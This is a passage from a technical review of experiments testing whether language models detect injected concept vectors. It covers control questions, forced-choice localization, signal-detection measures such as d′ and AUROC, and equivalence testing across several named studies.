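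Lederman and Mahowald then wrote controls that keep the format of the detection prompt but describe a different event, and tested them mainly on Qwen. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model hands that it can feel. In another, Donald Trump may be injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With concepts injected at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen reported feeling hands on 29% of trials, and agreed that Trump was injecting thoughts into the cow's mind in 16.3% of its coherent answers. Without an injection, it never agreed about the cow. Both rates are far higher than those for most of the plain questions, so a control that lacks the experimental setting can badly underestimate how much the injection pushes the model toward yes.

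Lederman and Mahowald found that no control of this kind reached the detection rate at the layers they tested, and they conclude that an introspective effect remains there. Qwen's average detection rate of 53.9% at layer 30 is about 25 percentage points above the rate for hands and 38 above the rate for the cow. But the earlier warning about rates also applies here, because a higher rate can come from a smaller shift. If the detection question started at a logit difference of −3 and the hands question at −5, rates of 54% and 29% would correspond to shifts of 3.2 and 4.1, so the hands question would have shifted more. The published rates don't include the starting points, so they can't show which question shifted more.

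### The question about another model

As a third-person control, Lederman and Mahowald inject the vector into Qwen or Llama while it reads a transcript in which a researcher asks another model whether it detects an injected thought. The reading model must then judge whether the other model had a thought injected, though the transcript contains no evidence either way. At many layers, the reading models said yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves, so a high detection rate at those layers is weak evidence that a model has noticed its own injection.

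At the earlier layers, roughly 20 to 35 in Qwen, the model answered yes much less often in the third-person condition than in the ordinary detection task. In a previous version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. But the third-person prompt is much longer than the detection prompt, so they also tested long prompts in which the transcript shows a conversation with the model itself. The yes rates at early layers were about as low as in the third-person condition, and they lost confidence in their interpretation. The gap seems to come from the length of the prompt rather than the difference between self and other.

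Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short third-person prompt, which asks Qwen about thoughts injected into a second participant called Chat. Qwen reported injections in the other party far more often than it had with the long prompt, though often still significantly less than in itself. They regard the remaining gap as some support for direct access, but they are less confident than before because the results depend so much on the wording and the prompt gives Chat a role that the model has never seen.

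This revision also weakens the case for their choice of layers. They had focused on layers 20 to 35 partly because third-person reports were rare there, but the long prompt may be why those reports were rare. The questions about hands and the cow are better controls for these layers because their prompts are about as short as the detection prompt.

### Which controls are fair

A control question can be too different from the detection question or too similar to it. Plain falsehoods are usually too different, because the model strongly favors no from the start and nothing in the prompt makes yes a reasonable answer. The question about hands may be too similar. The model has been told that the researcher will alter its internals on half the trials, so if it registers something unusual, it has some reason to say yes. Subtracting those yes answers would remove part of the genuine detection. The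 third-person question has the same problem, because a model might register an anomaly in its own state and attribute it to the model in the transcript.

The cow question largely avoids both problems. It has the same format as the detection question, but its correct answer doesn't depend on the model's internal state. Its yes rate of 16.3% is probably the fairest published estimate of how often the injection alone produces a yes at layer 30 and strength 6, although a proper correction would need the logit differences.

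Current evidence for an effect that survives correction is strongest for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, when the prompt includes the explanatory document and the vector is applied only to the earlier turn. Qwen3-235B probably retains an effect at layer 30, but its size in logits is unknown, and at many other layers little or no effect remains after correction with the third-person control. Llama-3.1-8B and Godet's Mistral model show no sign of such an effect in their yes-or-no answers. The results for Claude Opus 4.1 are consistent with genuine detection, but the published controls differ too much from the detection test to rule out a moderate push toward yes.

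A good set of control questions should meet these conditions:

- The correct answer doesn't depend on whether the experimenter injected anything.
- Without an injection, the logit differences lie close to that of the detection question, or on both sides of it so that the experimenter can fit a curve.
- The control prompts have the same number of turns, roughly the same length and the same answer instructions as the detection prompt, and the vector goes into the corresponding tokens.
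- The concepts have no obvious connection with the questions. A vector for "confusion", which the commenter on Godet's post tried, moved the detection and control questions together.
- Some questions have the answer yes, and one reverses the detection question.

Sridharan's reversed question was "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A model that detects the injection should move toward no on this question, and further than it does on questions about plain truths. Qwen3-235B moved toward no on both, so without the plain truths for comparison, its answer to the reversed question could have looked like detection. A smaller, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model moved strongly toward yes, the wrong answer on an injection trial.

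These controls take little computing time. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the experimenter needs only the logits at the first answer token, so each question requires one pass through the model and doesn't need a judge. Asking 20 control questions for each of 50 concepts at six strengths takes 6,000 passes per layer, plus one pass per question without an injection.

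## Replacing yes-or-no with forced choice

Control questions can estimate how far an injection pushes a model toward yes, but the estimate depends on which questions the experimenter asks. A forced-choice task avoids this problem because none of its answers is "yes". The experimenter tells the model that one of several sentences contains an injected thought and asks which one. If the injected vector adds the same amount to the score of every answer, the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

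The model may still be biased toward the first sentence, or the label "7", regardless of which sentence contains the injection. These biases are easier to deal with than a push toward answering yes, because the experimenter can move the injection to another sentence and keep everything else the same.

### Finding one injected sentence among ten

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues ran this task, called sentence localization, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is the model whose yes-or-no answers showed no sign of detection once they had subtracted the shift on control questions. A trial has five steps:

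1. The experimenter draws ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", from a pool of 100 and numbers them.
2. The model reads an explanation of injected thoughts, the ten sentences, and a question about where the injected thought is.
3. The program adds the concept vector to every token of sentence 1 and leaves the other nine sentences alone.
4. The reply starts with a scripted claim to have detected an injected thought, which breaks off after the word "SENTENCE". The program compares the model's scores for "1" to "10" as the next token and takes the highest as the answer.
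5. The experimenter repeats this with the same sentences and the same vector, but injects into sentence 2, then sentence 3, and so on up to sentence 10.

The scripted opening prevents the model from denying the injection. Godet, who ran an earlier version of the task, argues that the task therefore isolates the ability to localize an injection, whereas Lindsey's question also requires the model to be willing and able to say that it detected something.

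Llama's best score was 88% correct, compared with 10% for guessing, with injections at layer 2 and strength 5. It scored 76% at layer 3 with the same strength and 65% at layer 4 with strength 8, but no better than chance at layers 11 to 20. Accuracy also varied by concept, and every answer was correct for "Origami" at layer 0 and strength 2. The 88% is the highest score among 77 combinations of layer and strength and comes from only ten concepts, so another list of concepts could give a noticeably different figure.

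To explain the collapse in later layers, Hahami and colleagues examined a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2. Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most toward the injected sentence, but the answer took many more layers to form. When the researchers converted the model's intermediate states into answers, 28% were correct at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 may leave too few layers for the answer to form.

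The later injections were probably also weaker relative to the activations. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rubin and colleagues kept the relative strength constant and still found much lower accuracy at layer 6 than at layer 0.

### Rotating positions and shuffling labels

Step 5 prevents a preference for one position from raising the score. A model that always answers "3" is right on one of the ten injections and scores 10%. If the experimenter had always injected into sentence 3, it would have scored 100%. Rotating the injection also protects against vectors that promote a particular number. One of Hahami and colleagues' concepts was Fibonacci numbers, and its vector might well make the model more likely to answer "5" wherever they inject it, but that answer would be correct for only one of the ten injections.

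Rotation doesn't separate a sentence's position from its label, because the fourth sentence always has the number 4. Zou and colleagues therefore also shuffled the labels, so that the fourth candidate might be number 7. They used ten single tokens instead of sentences and allowed an eleventh answer, "none", which was correct on clean trials without an injection. They tested digits, letters and number words as labels. The results for digits were:

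| Model | Correct position, ordered labels | Correct position, shuffled labels | "None" on clean trials, ordered labels | "None" on clean trials, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 44% | 97% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 62% | 93% | 90% |

All three models stayed well above 10% with shuffled labels, so a fixed link between position and label can't explain their success. Llama's accuracy fell by half, but this doesn't prove it had relied on such a link. Shuffling also adds a step at which the model can fail, because it has to look up the label of the position it has found.

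The "none" option lets the experimenter count false alarms, but it also brings back the criterion, because the model must decide whether its evidence is strong enough to name a position. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position on 26 of 30 clean trials, while Qwen did so on 3. On trials with an injection, Qwen may therefore have answered "none" where Llama would have named the correct position. To compare sensitivity, the experimenter should also score the same trials with "none" excluded. This requires no new runs because the model has already assigned a score to every label.

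These accuracies are also higher than they would be for a random sample of concepts. Zou and colleagues searched the English words in each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the model localized best, and used 100 of them in the final test. They also chose candidate tokens for which the model had no strong position preferences. Selecting concepts and tokens this way is reasonable in a study of mechanisms, which needs many successful trials, but the resulting accuracies don't estimate how well the models localize concepts in general.

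### Converting the proportion correct to d′

With two alternatives, the injected sentence produces evidence centred on d′ and the other produces evidence centred on 0, each with a spread of 1. The model picks the larger value. The difference between the two values has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability p that it is positive is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Solving for d′ gives

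d′ = √2·z(p)

With ten alternatives, the injected sentence must beat nine others. If its evidence is x, each of the others falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all nine do so with probability Φ(x)⁹. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

p = ∫ φ(x − d′)·Φ(x)⁹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. No simple formula solves this for d′, so a program tries different values until the integral matches the observed proportion. For m alternatives, the exponent is m − 1.

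| d′ | Correct with 2 alternatives | Correct with 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 34% |
| 2 | 92% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |

Unlike percentages, d′ values can be compared between tasks with different numbers of alternatives. Hahami and colleagues' 88% with ten sentences corresponds to a d′ of 2.86, but with five sentences, 88% would correspond to only 2.47. Rubin and colleagues used nine sentences, so their 89.6% at layer 0 corresponds to a d′ of 2.90 and their 37.7% at layer 6 to 1.05.

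It assumes that the evidence from each sentence is independent, that the spreads are equal and that the model doesn't prefer any position. If it does, rotation keeps the preference from inflating the score, but the preference still lowers it. Suppose a model with a d′ of 1.35 strongly favors sentence 1 of two. It might be right on 99% of trials with the injection in sentence 1 and 32% with the injection in sentence 2. The average, 66%, gives a d′ of about 0.6. The experimenter can recover the true value by converting the two proportions separately:

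d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)] / √2

This fails if the preference is so strong that the model always gives the same answer. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model which of two numbers written in digits was larger. The model scored 50.0%, which he attributes to pure position bias. Because a chance score can come from a strong preference as well as from a lack of sensitivity, a report should give the accuracy for each position.

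The noise behind this d′ is more like a listener's noise than the noise in Lindsey's task is. The model's errors come from differences between sentences, positions and concepts, and the uninjected sentences vary from trial to trial, as the background hiss does in a listening experiment.

### When the answer misses available information

Rubin and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled trials. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and predicts which sentence received the injection. The researchers tested OLMo 3 32B at several stages of its training, with injections at layer 0 and strength 4. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected by chance. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model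 89.6%.

A chance score in a forced-choice task therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. Forced choice removes the bias toward answering yes, but the model still has to understand the question and convert a trace of the injection into a number. The gap between the probe's score and the model's also depends on the layer. In the finished base model, with injections at layer 6, the probe scored 83.1% and the model 37.7%.

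Forced choice also works with disturbances that have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations on one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They either set random entries of the activations to zero and scaled up the rest (dropout) or added a random number to each entry (Gaussian noise). They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. With strong enough disturbances, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%.

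Olmo 3.1 32B scored below 50% at low injection strengths because it answered "neither", even though the scripted start of its reply called for A or B. Fornasiere and colleagues then compared only the scores the model gave to "A" and "B". The choice is forced only if the scoring excludes every other answer, so reports should say whether it does.

They also disturbed one of the two sentences and asked which sentence was about a certain topic, such as animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would score 50%. Each model scored at least 95% until the disturbance became too strong, and every model could localize disturbances weaker than that. This leaves a usable range of strengths, which for Qwen3-32B ran from a dropout rate of 18%, below which the model localized at chance, to 54%, above which it began to misunderstand the sentences.

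### Comparing two strengths

In strength comparison, the model must say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Hahami and colleagues add the same concept vector to both sentences, for example with strength 7 in sentence 1 and strength 3 in sentence 2, and compare the model's scores for "1" and "2". They then swap the strengths and ask again, so a model that always answers "1" is right 50% of the time.

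They tested four pairs of strengths on Llama-3.1-8B, with ten concepts and 30 pairs of sentences. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. These accuracies correspond to d′ values of 1.35 and 0.87, which measure how well the model distinguished the two strengths, not how well it distinguished an injection from no injection. At layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%, close to chance.

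Hahami and colleagues also measured the model's preference for "1" or "2" without an injection and subtracted it from the difference between the two scores. This removes a constant position bias, so the 83% is the accuracy of the corrected scores. The model's actual answers could be less accurate because they don't include this correction.

### Just-noticeable differences and Weber's law

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer can detect at a stated rate, often 75% correct with two alternatives. Someone holding a weight of 100 grams might need an extra 5 grams to notice a change, and someone holding 200 grams an extra 10. Weber's law states that the just-noticeable difference ΔS is proportional to the stimulus S:

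ΔS/S = k

The constant k is called the Weber fraction, and in this example it is 0.05.

No published study seems to have tested Weber's law with injected vectors, although a strength-comparison task makes this straightforward. The experimenter injects the vector into one sentence at a standard strength, say 2, and into another at strengths from 2.2 upward, then finds the just-noticeable difference, at which the model correctly picks the stronger injection 75% of the time. Repeating this with standards of 4 and 8 shows whether the just-noticeable difference doubles each time, as Weber's law predicts.

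Hahami and colleagues' results allow a rough test of Weber's law. Three of their pairs (strengths 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8) differ by 4, with ratios of 3, 2.33 and 2, so Weber's law predicts the best accuracy for 2 and 6. At layer 3, however, accuracy was higher for 3 and 7. If d′ grows in proportion to the difference in strength, the just-noticeable difference, taken as the difference that gives 75% accuracy, is about 4.4 for a standard of 2 and about 2.8 for a standard of 3. It therefore shrinks as the standard rises, whereas Weber's law predicts that it grows. But these figures come from two pairs at one layer, and the assumption of proportional growth is untested.

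The group's later study, *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, uses three pairs of strengths: 1 and 5, 2 and 10, and 10 and 50. The ratio is 5 in each pair, so Weber's law predicts equal accuracy. Hahami and colleagues report only averages over the pairs, but separate results for each pair would test this prediction directly.

The law may well fail for strong injections, because layers respond mainly to the direction of the residual stream. If the injected vector is perpendicular to the activation, raising its relative strength from 1 to 2 turns the stream by another 18 degrees, but raising it from 4 to 8 turns the stream by only another 7. Two strengths in a fixed ratio should therefore become harder to tell apart as both increase.

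The nearest comparison is Cacioli's work on how models represent numbers in text. He recorded activations in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In all 16 layers of each model's later half, the distances between activations followed the differences between the numbers' logarithms better than the differences between the numbers themselves. One would expect this logarithmic spacing from Weber's law, since pairs of numbers with the same ratio are then equally far apart.

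The models' choices matched this spacing only in part. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, using mixed formats such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 5% greater to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller one. He estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the range for people comparing numbers, although the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. Both models also spaced durations and distances logarithmically but were no more accurate than chance at comparing them, perhaps because the comparisons mixed units such as minutes and hours.

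Even if researchers found that a model represents injection strength on a logarithmic scale, they would still have to measure its choices to establish Weber's law. The analogy with numbers is also limited, because models learn about the sizes of numbers from large amounts of text, but ordinary training does not teach them to rank the lengths of vectors added to their activations.

### Training a model to localize

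In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues first tested six Llama and Gemma models without fine-tuning them. With five sentences to choose from, the best accuracy was at or below the chance level of 20% for Llama-1B, about 65% for Llama-3B and about 88% for Llama-8B. They then trained the Llama models on localization with ten sentences. For each example, they chose the injected sentence, layer and strength at random and adjusted the weights to make the correct sentence number more likely.

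Averaged over all layers and strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% for Llama-1B, from 14.4% to 34.7% for Llama-3B, and from 16.8% to 28.3% for Llama-8B. The test concepts didn't appear in training, so the models hadn't just memorized particular vectors. But the neutral sentences came from the same pool of 100 used in training, so it's unclear how well the skill carries over to other text.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to strength comparison, a task they hadn't trained the model on. Llama-1B's average accuracy there rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. With two alternatives, 52.2% is barely above chance, and 30.2% is surprisingly low. Because every trial swaps the strengths, a model that ignored the injections would score 50%. Either the model tended to choose the weaker injection, or the scoring differed from its description. They write that each half of a trial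 counts separately. If a trial instead counted only when the model answered both halves correctly, independent guessing would give 25%, and the rise to 52.2% would be a real improvement.

The published results are also inconsistent: for a version of Llama-8B trained on random vectors, the main table gives 44.1% on strength comparison and the appendix gives 10.0%. Llama-1B's improvement in localization is large enough to be convincing, but the evidence for transfer will remain weak until the researchers resolve these problems.

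### Does pointing require a representation of one's own state?

A model might identify the sentence where a vector was injected without any representation of its own state. Rubin and colleagues give the best evidence for this objection. They injected vectors into an untrained OLMo 3 32B, whose weights were still random, and their probe identified the right sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Attention therefore carries a trace of the injection to later tokens even without training. The model then only has to learn to connect that trace to a number, which is much simpler than inspecting its own computation.

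Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspective. They count it as introspective if the report depends on the internal change, the model doesn't infer the change from text it has written, and the vector doesn't translate directly into an answer. The task meets the first two conditions by design, because the visible text is the same wherever the injection goes and the program reads only the first answer token.

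For the third condition, they copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into another. In each model, they found 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model names a position, and one or two "router heads" that influence which position it names. When the gate heads had outputs from a clean run, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads had outputs from an injected run. When the gate heads had outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads had outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

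These results count against the simplest shortcut, in which a vector at position 4 directly raises the score for "4". But a circuit with separate parts for detecting an anomaly and locating it could also find a misspelled word, so it need not represent the model's own state. Zou and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the models were responding to unusual words. They replaced one candidate with the concept word, or with a random word, and injected nothing. The models named the replaced position on 1% to 11% of trials. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because the ten candidates were already unrelated words and the replacement didn't stand out.

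When Fornasiere and colleagues asked models to find the sentence about animals, the models didn't choose the disturbed one, which shows more directly that the answer depends on the question. The researchers also checked whether the models were just choosing the less probable sentence. For most models, the disturbance didn't make the second sentence less probable, and often made it more probable. However, the questions about topics had obvious answers, which could hide a slight tendency to choose the disturbed sentence, just as asking about a plain falsehood can hide a tendency to say yes. A question without a clear answer, such as which sentence is better written, would be more sensitive to such a tendency.

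Psychologists face the same limit with people. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to a light far more accurately than chance while insisting that they see nothing. A high forced-choice score shows that the stimulus influences the observer's choice, but the observer may not be aware of the stimulus.

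## Reading evidence that the yes-or-no answer hides

A listener who answers no in a hearing test may have been certain that there was no tone, or may have almost said yes. Similarly, a language model's most likely answer is "no" whether it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1% or 40%. With an open model, the experimenter can keep the yes-or-no question and read that probability directly.

### From confidence ratings to logit differences

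Psychophysicists recover this information by asking listeners how confident they are. The listener answers on a scale from 1 ("certainly no tone") to 6 ("certainly a tone"), and the experimenter scores the same answers under five criteria. The strictest counts only a 6 as yes, the next counts a 5 or a 6, and so on. Each criterion gives a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, and plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the listener can't hear the tone at all, the points lie on the diagonal, where H equals F. The better she hears it, the closer the curve comes to the corner where H is 1 and F is 0.

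The curve can also be used to check whether the two evidence distributions have equal spreads, which yes-or-no answers can't reveal. If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. If the slope is far from 1, d′ depends on the criterion, and the area under the ROC curve is a safer summary.

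This area is the AUROC, the probability that a random injection trial has more evidence than a random catch trial, with ties counted as half. For normal distributions with equal spreads, it is Φ(d′/√2), which is also the proportion correct in two-alternative forced choice.

With a model, the logit difference Δ can replace the confidence rating. The experimenter scripts the start of the reply, for example "The answer is", so that the next token settles the answer. She then adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer and computes

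Δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

The table shows six invented trials, sorted by Δ. The last two columns give H and F if the experimenter counts the trial in that row and all those above it as yes.

| Trial | Δ | P(yes) | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | −1.0 | 27% | 1/3 | 0 |
| Injection | −2.5 | 7.6% | 2/3 | 0 |
| Catch | −3.0 | 4.7% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Injection | −4.0 | 1.8% | 1 | 1/3 |
| Catch | −4.5 | 1.1% | 1 | 2/3 |
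| Catch | −5.0 | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 2/3 over the first third of its width and 1 over the rest, so its area is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or 0.89. Counting pairs gives the same result, because the injection trial has the higher Δ in eight of the nine possible pairings of an injection trial with a catch trial.

Every Δ is below zero, so if the program always picks the likelier word, this model answers no on all six trials and H − F is zero. The AUROC is still 8/9, or about 0.89, because it depends only on how the trials rank by Δ. Adding 10 to every Δ would make the model always answer yes and leave the AUROC unchanged. Six trials are far too few for a real experiment, because a model with no information would reach 8/9 or better in one such experiment out of ten.

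An AUROC based on logits is also easy to inflate. If all catch trials use the same prompt, they all have the same Δ, say −6.00. If every injection then raises Δ to −5.99, the AUROC is a perfect 1, although the shift is too small to change any answer. The experimenter should therefore vary the catch prompts and report the average shift in logits next to the AUROC. A direct push toward yes inflates the AUROC too. In the Llama model that Hahami and colleagues tested, for example, injection at layer 0 would probably give a high AUROC on the detection question, although it shifted responses to the control question just as much. A second AUROC, computed from control questions, shows how much of the first could come from the push.

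### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used this approach on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model processed a first message and a scripted reply. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect an injection only from what it had stored while processing the earlier tokens. They averaged P(yes) over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

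With no further explanation in the prompt, P(yes) was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. "No" was the most likely answer in both cases. An experimenter who sampled answers would need about 39,000 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between these rates.

The researchers then added a document that explains how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The hit rate, P(yes) on injection trials, rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. A greater readiness to say yes can't explain this, because a criterion shift large enough to produce that hit rate would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 35%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.1 to 2.2, though these values are rough because each rate averages over concepts that differ in how easily the model detects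 them.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which words are already likely there. Injection and catch trials did not differ until about layer 48. The gap was largest around layers 58 to 62, where P(yes) under injection approached 100%, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

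The result shows that the middle and late layers contain a signal that separates the two conditions and points toward the word "yes". It doesn't show that the model "knew" about the injection and then denied it, because the last layers are also part of the computation, and the lens reads a state that the model has not finished processing. The researchers suggest that post-training may weaken the signal near the output, but they didn't test this.

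They also replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, the random vectors raised P(yes) by 0.24 points and the concept vectors by 21.1, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

The results depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt described the injection accurately, balanced accuracy ranged from 42% to 70%, depending on which document, if any, came with it. The best of the 24 prompts reached 84.0%. It included Latin filler text and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" to the model. That question is easier, since a model could answer yes because a concept is active, without detecting that it was injected.

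The explanatory document doesn't help every model either. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% and raised the false-alarm rate to 97%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so the injection made this model less likely to say yes. The answers still carry information about the injection, but here a "no" is evidence that a concept was injected. An experimenter should try several prompts on each model and then test the chosen one on new concepts, because the best of 24 results will partly reflect luck.

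### Eight models with answers at chance

In the OWMI experiments, Ferrara asked eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, whether something had altered their computation. For the main comparison, Ferrara altered the residual stream at layer 16 while the models read questions from twelve standard benchmarks. The models replied at temperature 0 in a fixed format whose fields included a detection answer and a confidence. No model's answers distinguished altered runs from catch trials.

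The main result is a pooled AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, all from two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison across all eight models uses 508 pairs and gives a d′ of 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

This AUROC also differs from the one in the table above because it uses the yes-or-no answers. With only two possible scores, most pairs are ties, and the formula reduces to

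AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

So an AUROC of 0.5007 means that the models reported a change 0.14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. If a model always gives the same answer, an AUROC computed from its yes-or-no answers can't show whether it had any evidence of a change, and both models' answers were nearly constant. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B reported a change on 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of catch trials.

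Some of the separate results look like detection but rest on very few yes answers. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has a d′ of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.511 over 88 pairs. Two yes answers on altered runs and none on catch trials are enough to produce both figures, once the 1/(2N) rule replaces the false-alarm rate of zero in the d′ calculation.

Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was more informative than its answers. It answered no on 190 trials, but its average confidence was 0.86 on catch trials and 0.62 on altered runs. Ranking an unsure no above a sure no, as on the listener's six-point scale, gives an AUROC of 0.647, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

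This is the best sign of a graded signal in OWMI, but it needs replication. Ferrara selected it because it was the largest of eight estimates. The published interval of 0.57 to 0.72 is probably too narrow, because it treats all 190 reports as independent when they come from only 24 benchmark questions, which the model answered several times at temperature 0. An alteration might also make the model less confident in general. Asking for its confidence in an unrelated answer would test this.

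### Was there anything to detect?

Answers at chance are hard to interpret if the alteration left no trace or the experiment could not have registered a correct report. Ferrara checked for a trace by training linear probes to tell altered runs from catch trials. At layer 16, the probes were right on 95.8% of 48 recordings held out from training for Qwen2.5-7B, and on 75.0% for Mistral-7B. At layers 20 and 24, they made no errors for either model.

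A probe learns from labelled examples what an altered activation looks like, so its success doesn't mean that the untrained model can report the alteration.

To check the experiment itself, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, using 400 random directions that each replaced the activations at the first three tokens. On 100 new directions, the copy reported every alteration, and it gave no false alarms on 100 catch trials. The resulting d′ of 5.15 is the largest value possible under the 1/(2N) rule with 100 trials of each kind. If both error rates were at their 95% upper bound of about 3%, d′ would be 3.8, which is still very high. The scoring procedure was therefore not too crude to register a report. The result doesn't show that every alteration in the main experiments would be equally easy to learn to report.

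### Why a null result needs an equivalence test

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Suppose an experimenter reads Δ on 100 injection trials and 100 catch trials and gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The standard error is about 0.04, so the true value could be as high as 0.57.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that there is an effect large enough to matter, rather than no effect. The experimenter chooses a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and tests two hypotheses: that the AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ, and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. She can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin only if the data reject both. If the estimate is exactly 0.5 and the margin is 0.02, rejecting both takes about 1,100 trials of each kind.

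Ferrara turned the procedure around and reported the smallest margin at which both tests succeed. For an estimate above 0.5, this is

δ = AUROC − 0.5 + z(1 − p)·SE

where p is the significance level and SE the standard error. The result is 0.0011 at the 5% level and 0.0015 at the 0.01% level. Since these AUROCs come from yes-or-no answers, the second bound limits H − F to 0.3 percentage points.

The bound covers only sampling error, and changing the scoring rule matters far more. Ferrara normally dropped a pair if either reply was unreadable. Counting unreadable replies as no evidence of a change moved the pooled d′ from 0.004 to −0.122, because altered runs produced more of them. Neither result suggests detection, but the bound greatly understates the uncertainty about how the alteration affects the answers.

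### Why OWMI finds nothing where others find detection

Most of the alterations in OWMI have no meaning, while most of the studies that report detection inject concepts. This difference fits Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that random vectors hardly changed their model's answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because Fornasiere and colleagues' models could identify which of two sentences contained dropout or random noise. However, those disturbances were often strong, and the models had to choose one of the sentences.

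The strength of the alteration may explain part of the difference, but probably not for every model. The alteration changed Qwen2.5-7B's next-token probabilities considerably, but the change in Mistral-7B's, as measured by divergence, was only about a quarter as large.

Model size is a plausible factor, since the studies that found detection in yes-or-no answers mostly used models with 27 billion parameters or more, while the largest model in OWMI had 15 billion. But none of these studies tested small and large models with the same alteration and the same prompt, so the effect of size alone is unknown.

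The prompt is the best-supported explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection in the same model from almost none to 39.9% by changing only the text. In Qwen2.5-72B, balanced accuracy was 55% when the prompt described the injection without any document, and between 79% and 94% with any of their five documents, one of which was about gardening. OWMI's prompts included no such document. OWMI also scored the written answer. Without a document, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would have answered no on nearly every trial, so OWMI's main measure would have put it at chance too, despite the signal in its later layers.

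A useful next experiment would be to inject concepts into the OWMI models, add an explanatory document and measure Δ. Until someone does this, OWMI is good evidence that these models don't report meaningless alterations when asked directly, but only weak evidence about whether they have a graded signal for injected concepts.

### Injected pain states

Models can also fail to report meaningful injections. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had extracted by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while they completed neutral tasks. The models then said whether anything had changed and chose among pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing.

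The vector altered the text the models wrote, so a model could infer the injection from its own answers. Ferrara therefore gave each model the same transcript twice, once with the vector added back and once without it. Only a difference between the two reports counts as evidence of access to the internal state.

There was almost no evidence that the models could identify injected pain. In the smaller models, 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength produced no reports of pain. In the remaining one, Llama named pain on 4 of 120 trials with the vector and on 3 of the same 120 without it. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, half of which used an adapter meant to stop it from denying feelings. The evidence that models detected any change was little better. In one condition, Llama reported a change on 8 more trials out of 120 with the vector than without it, but this was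 one of 108 comparisons and could be due to chance.

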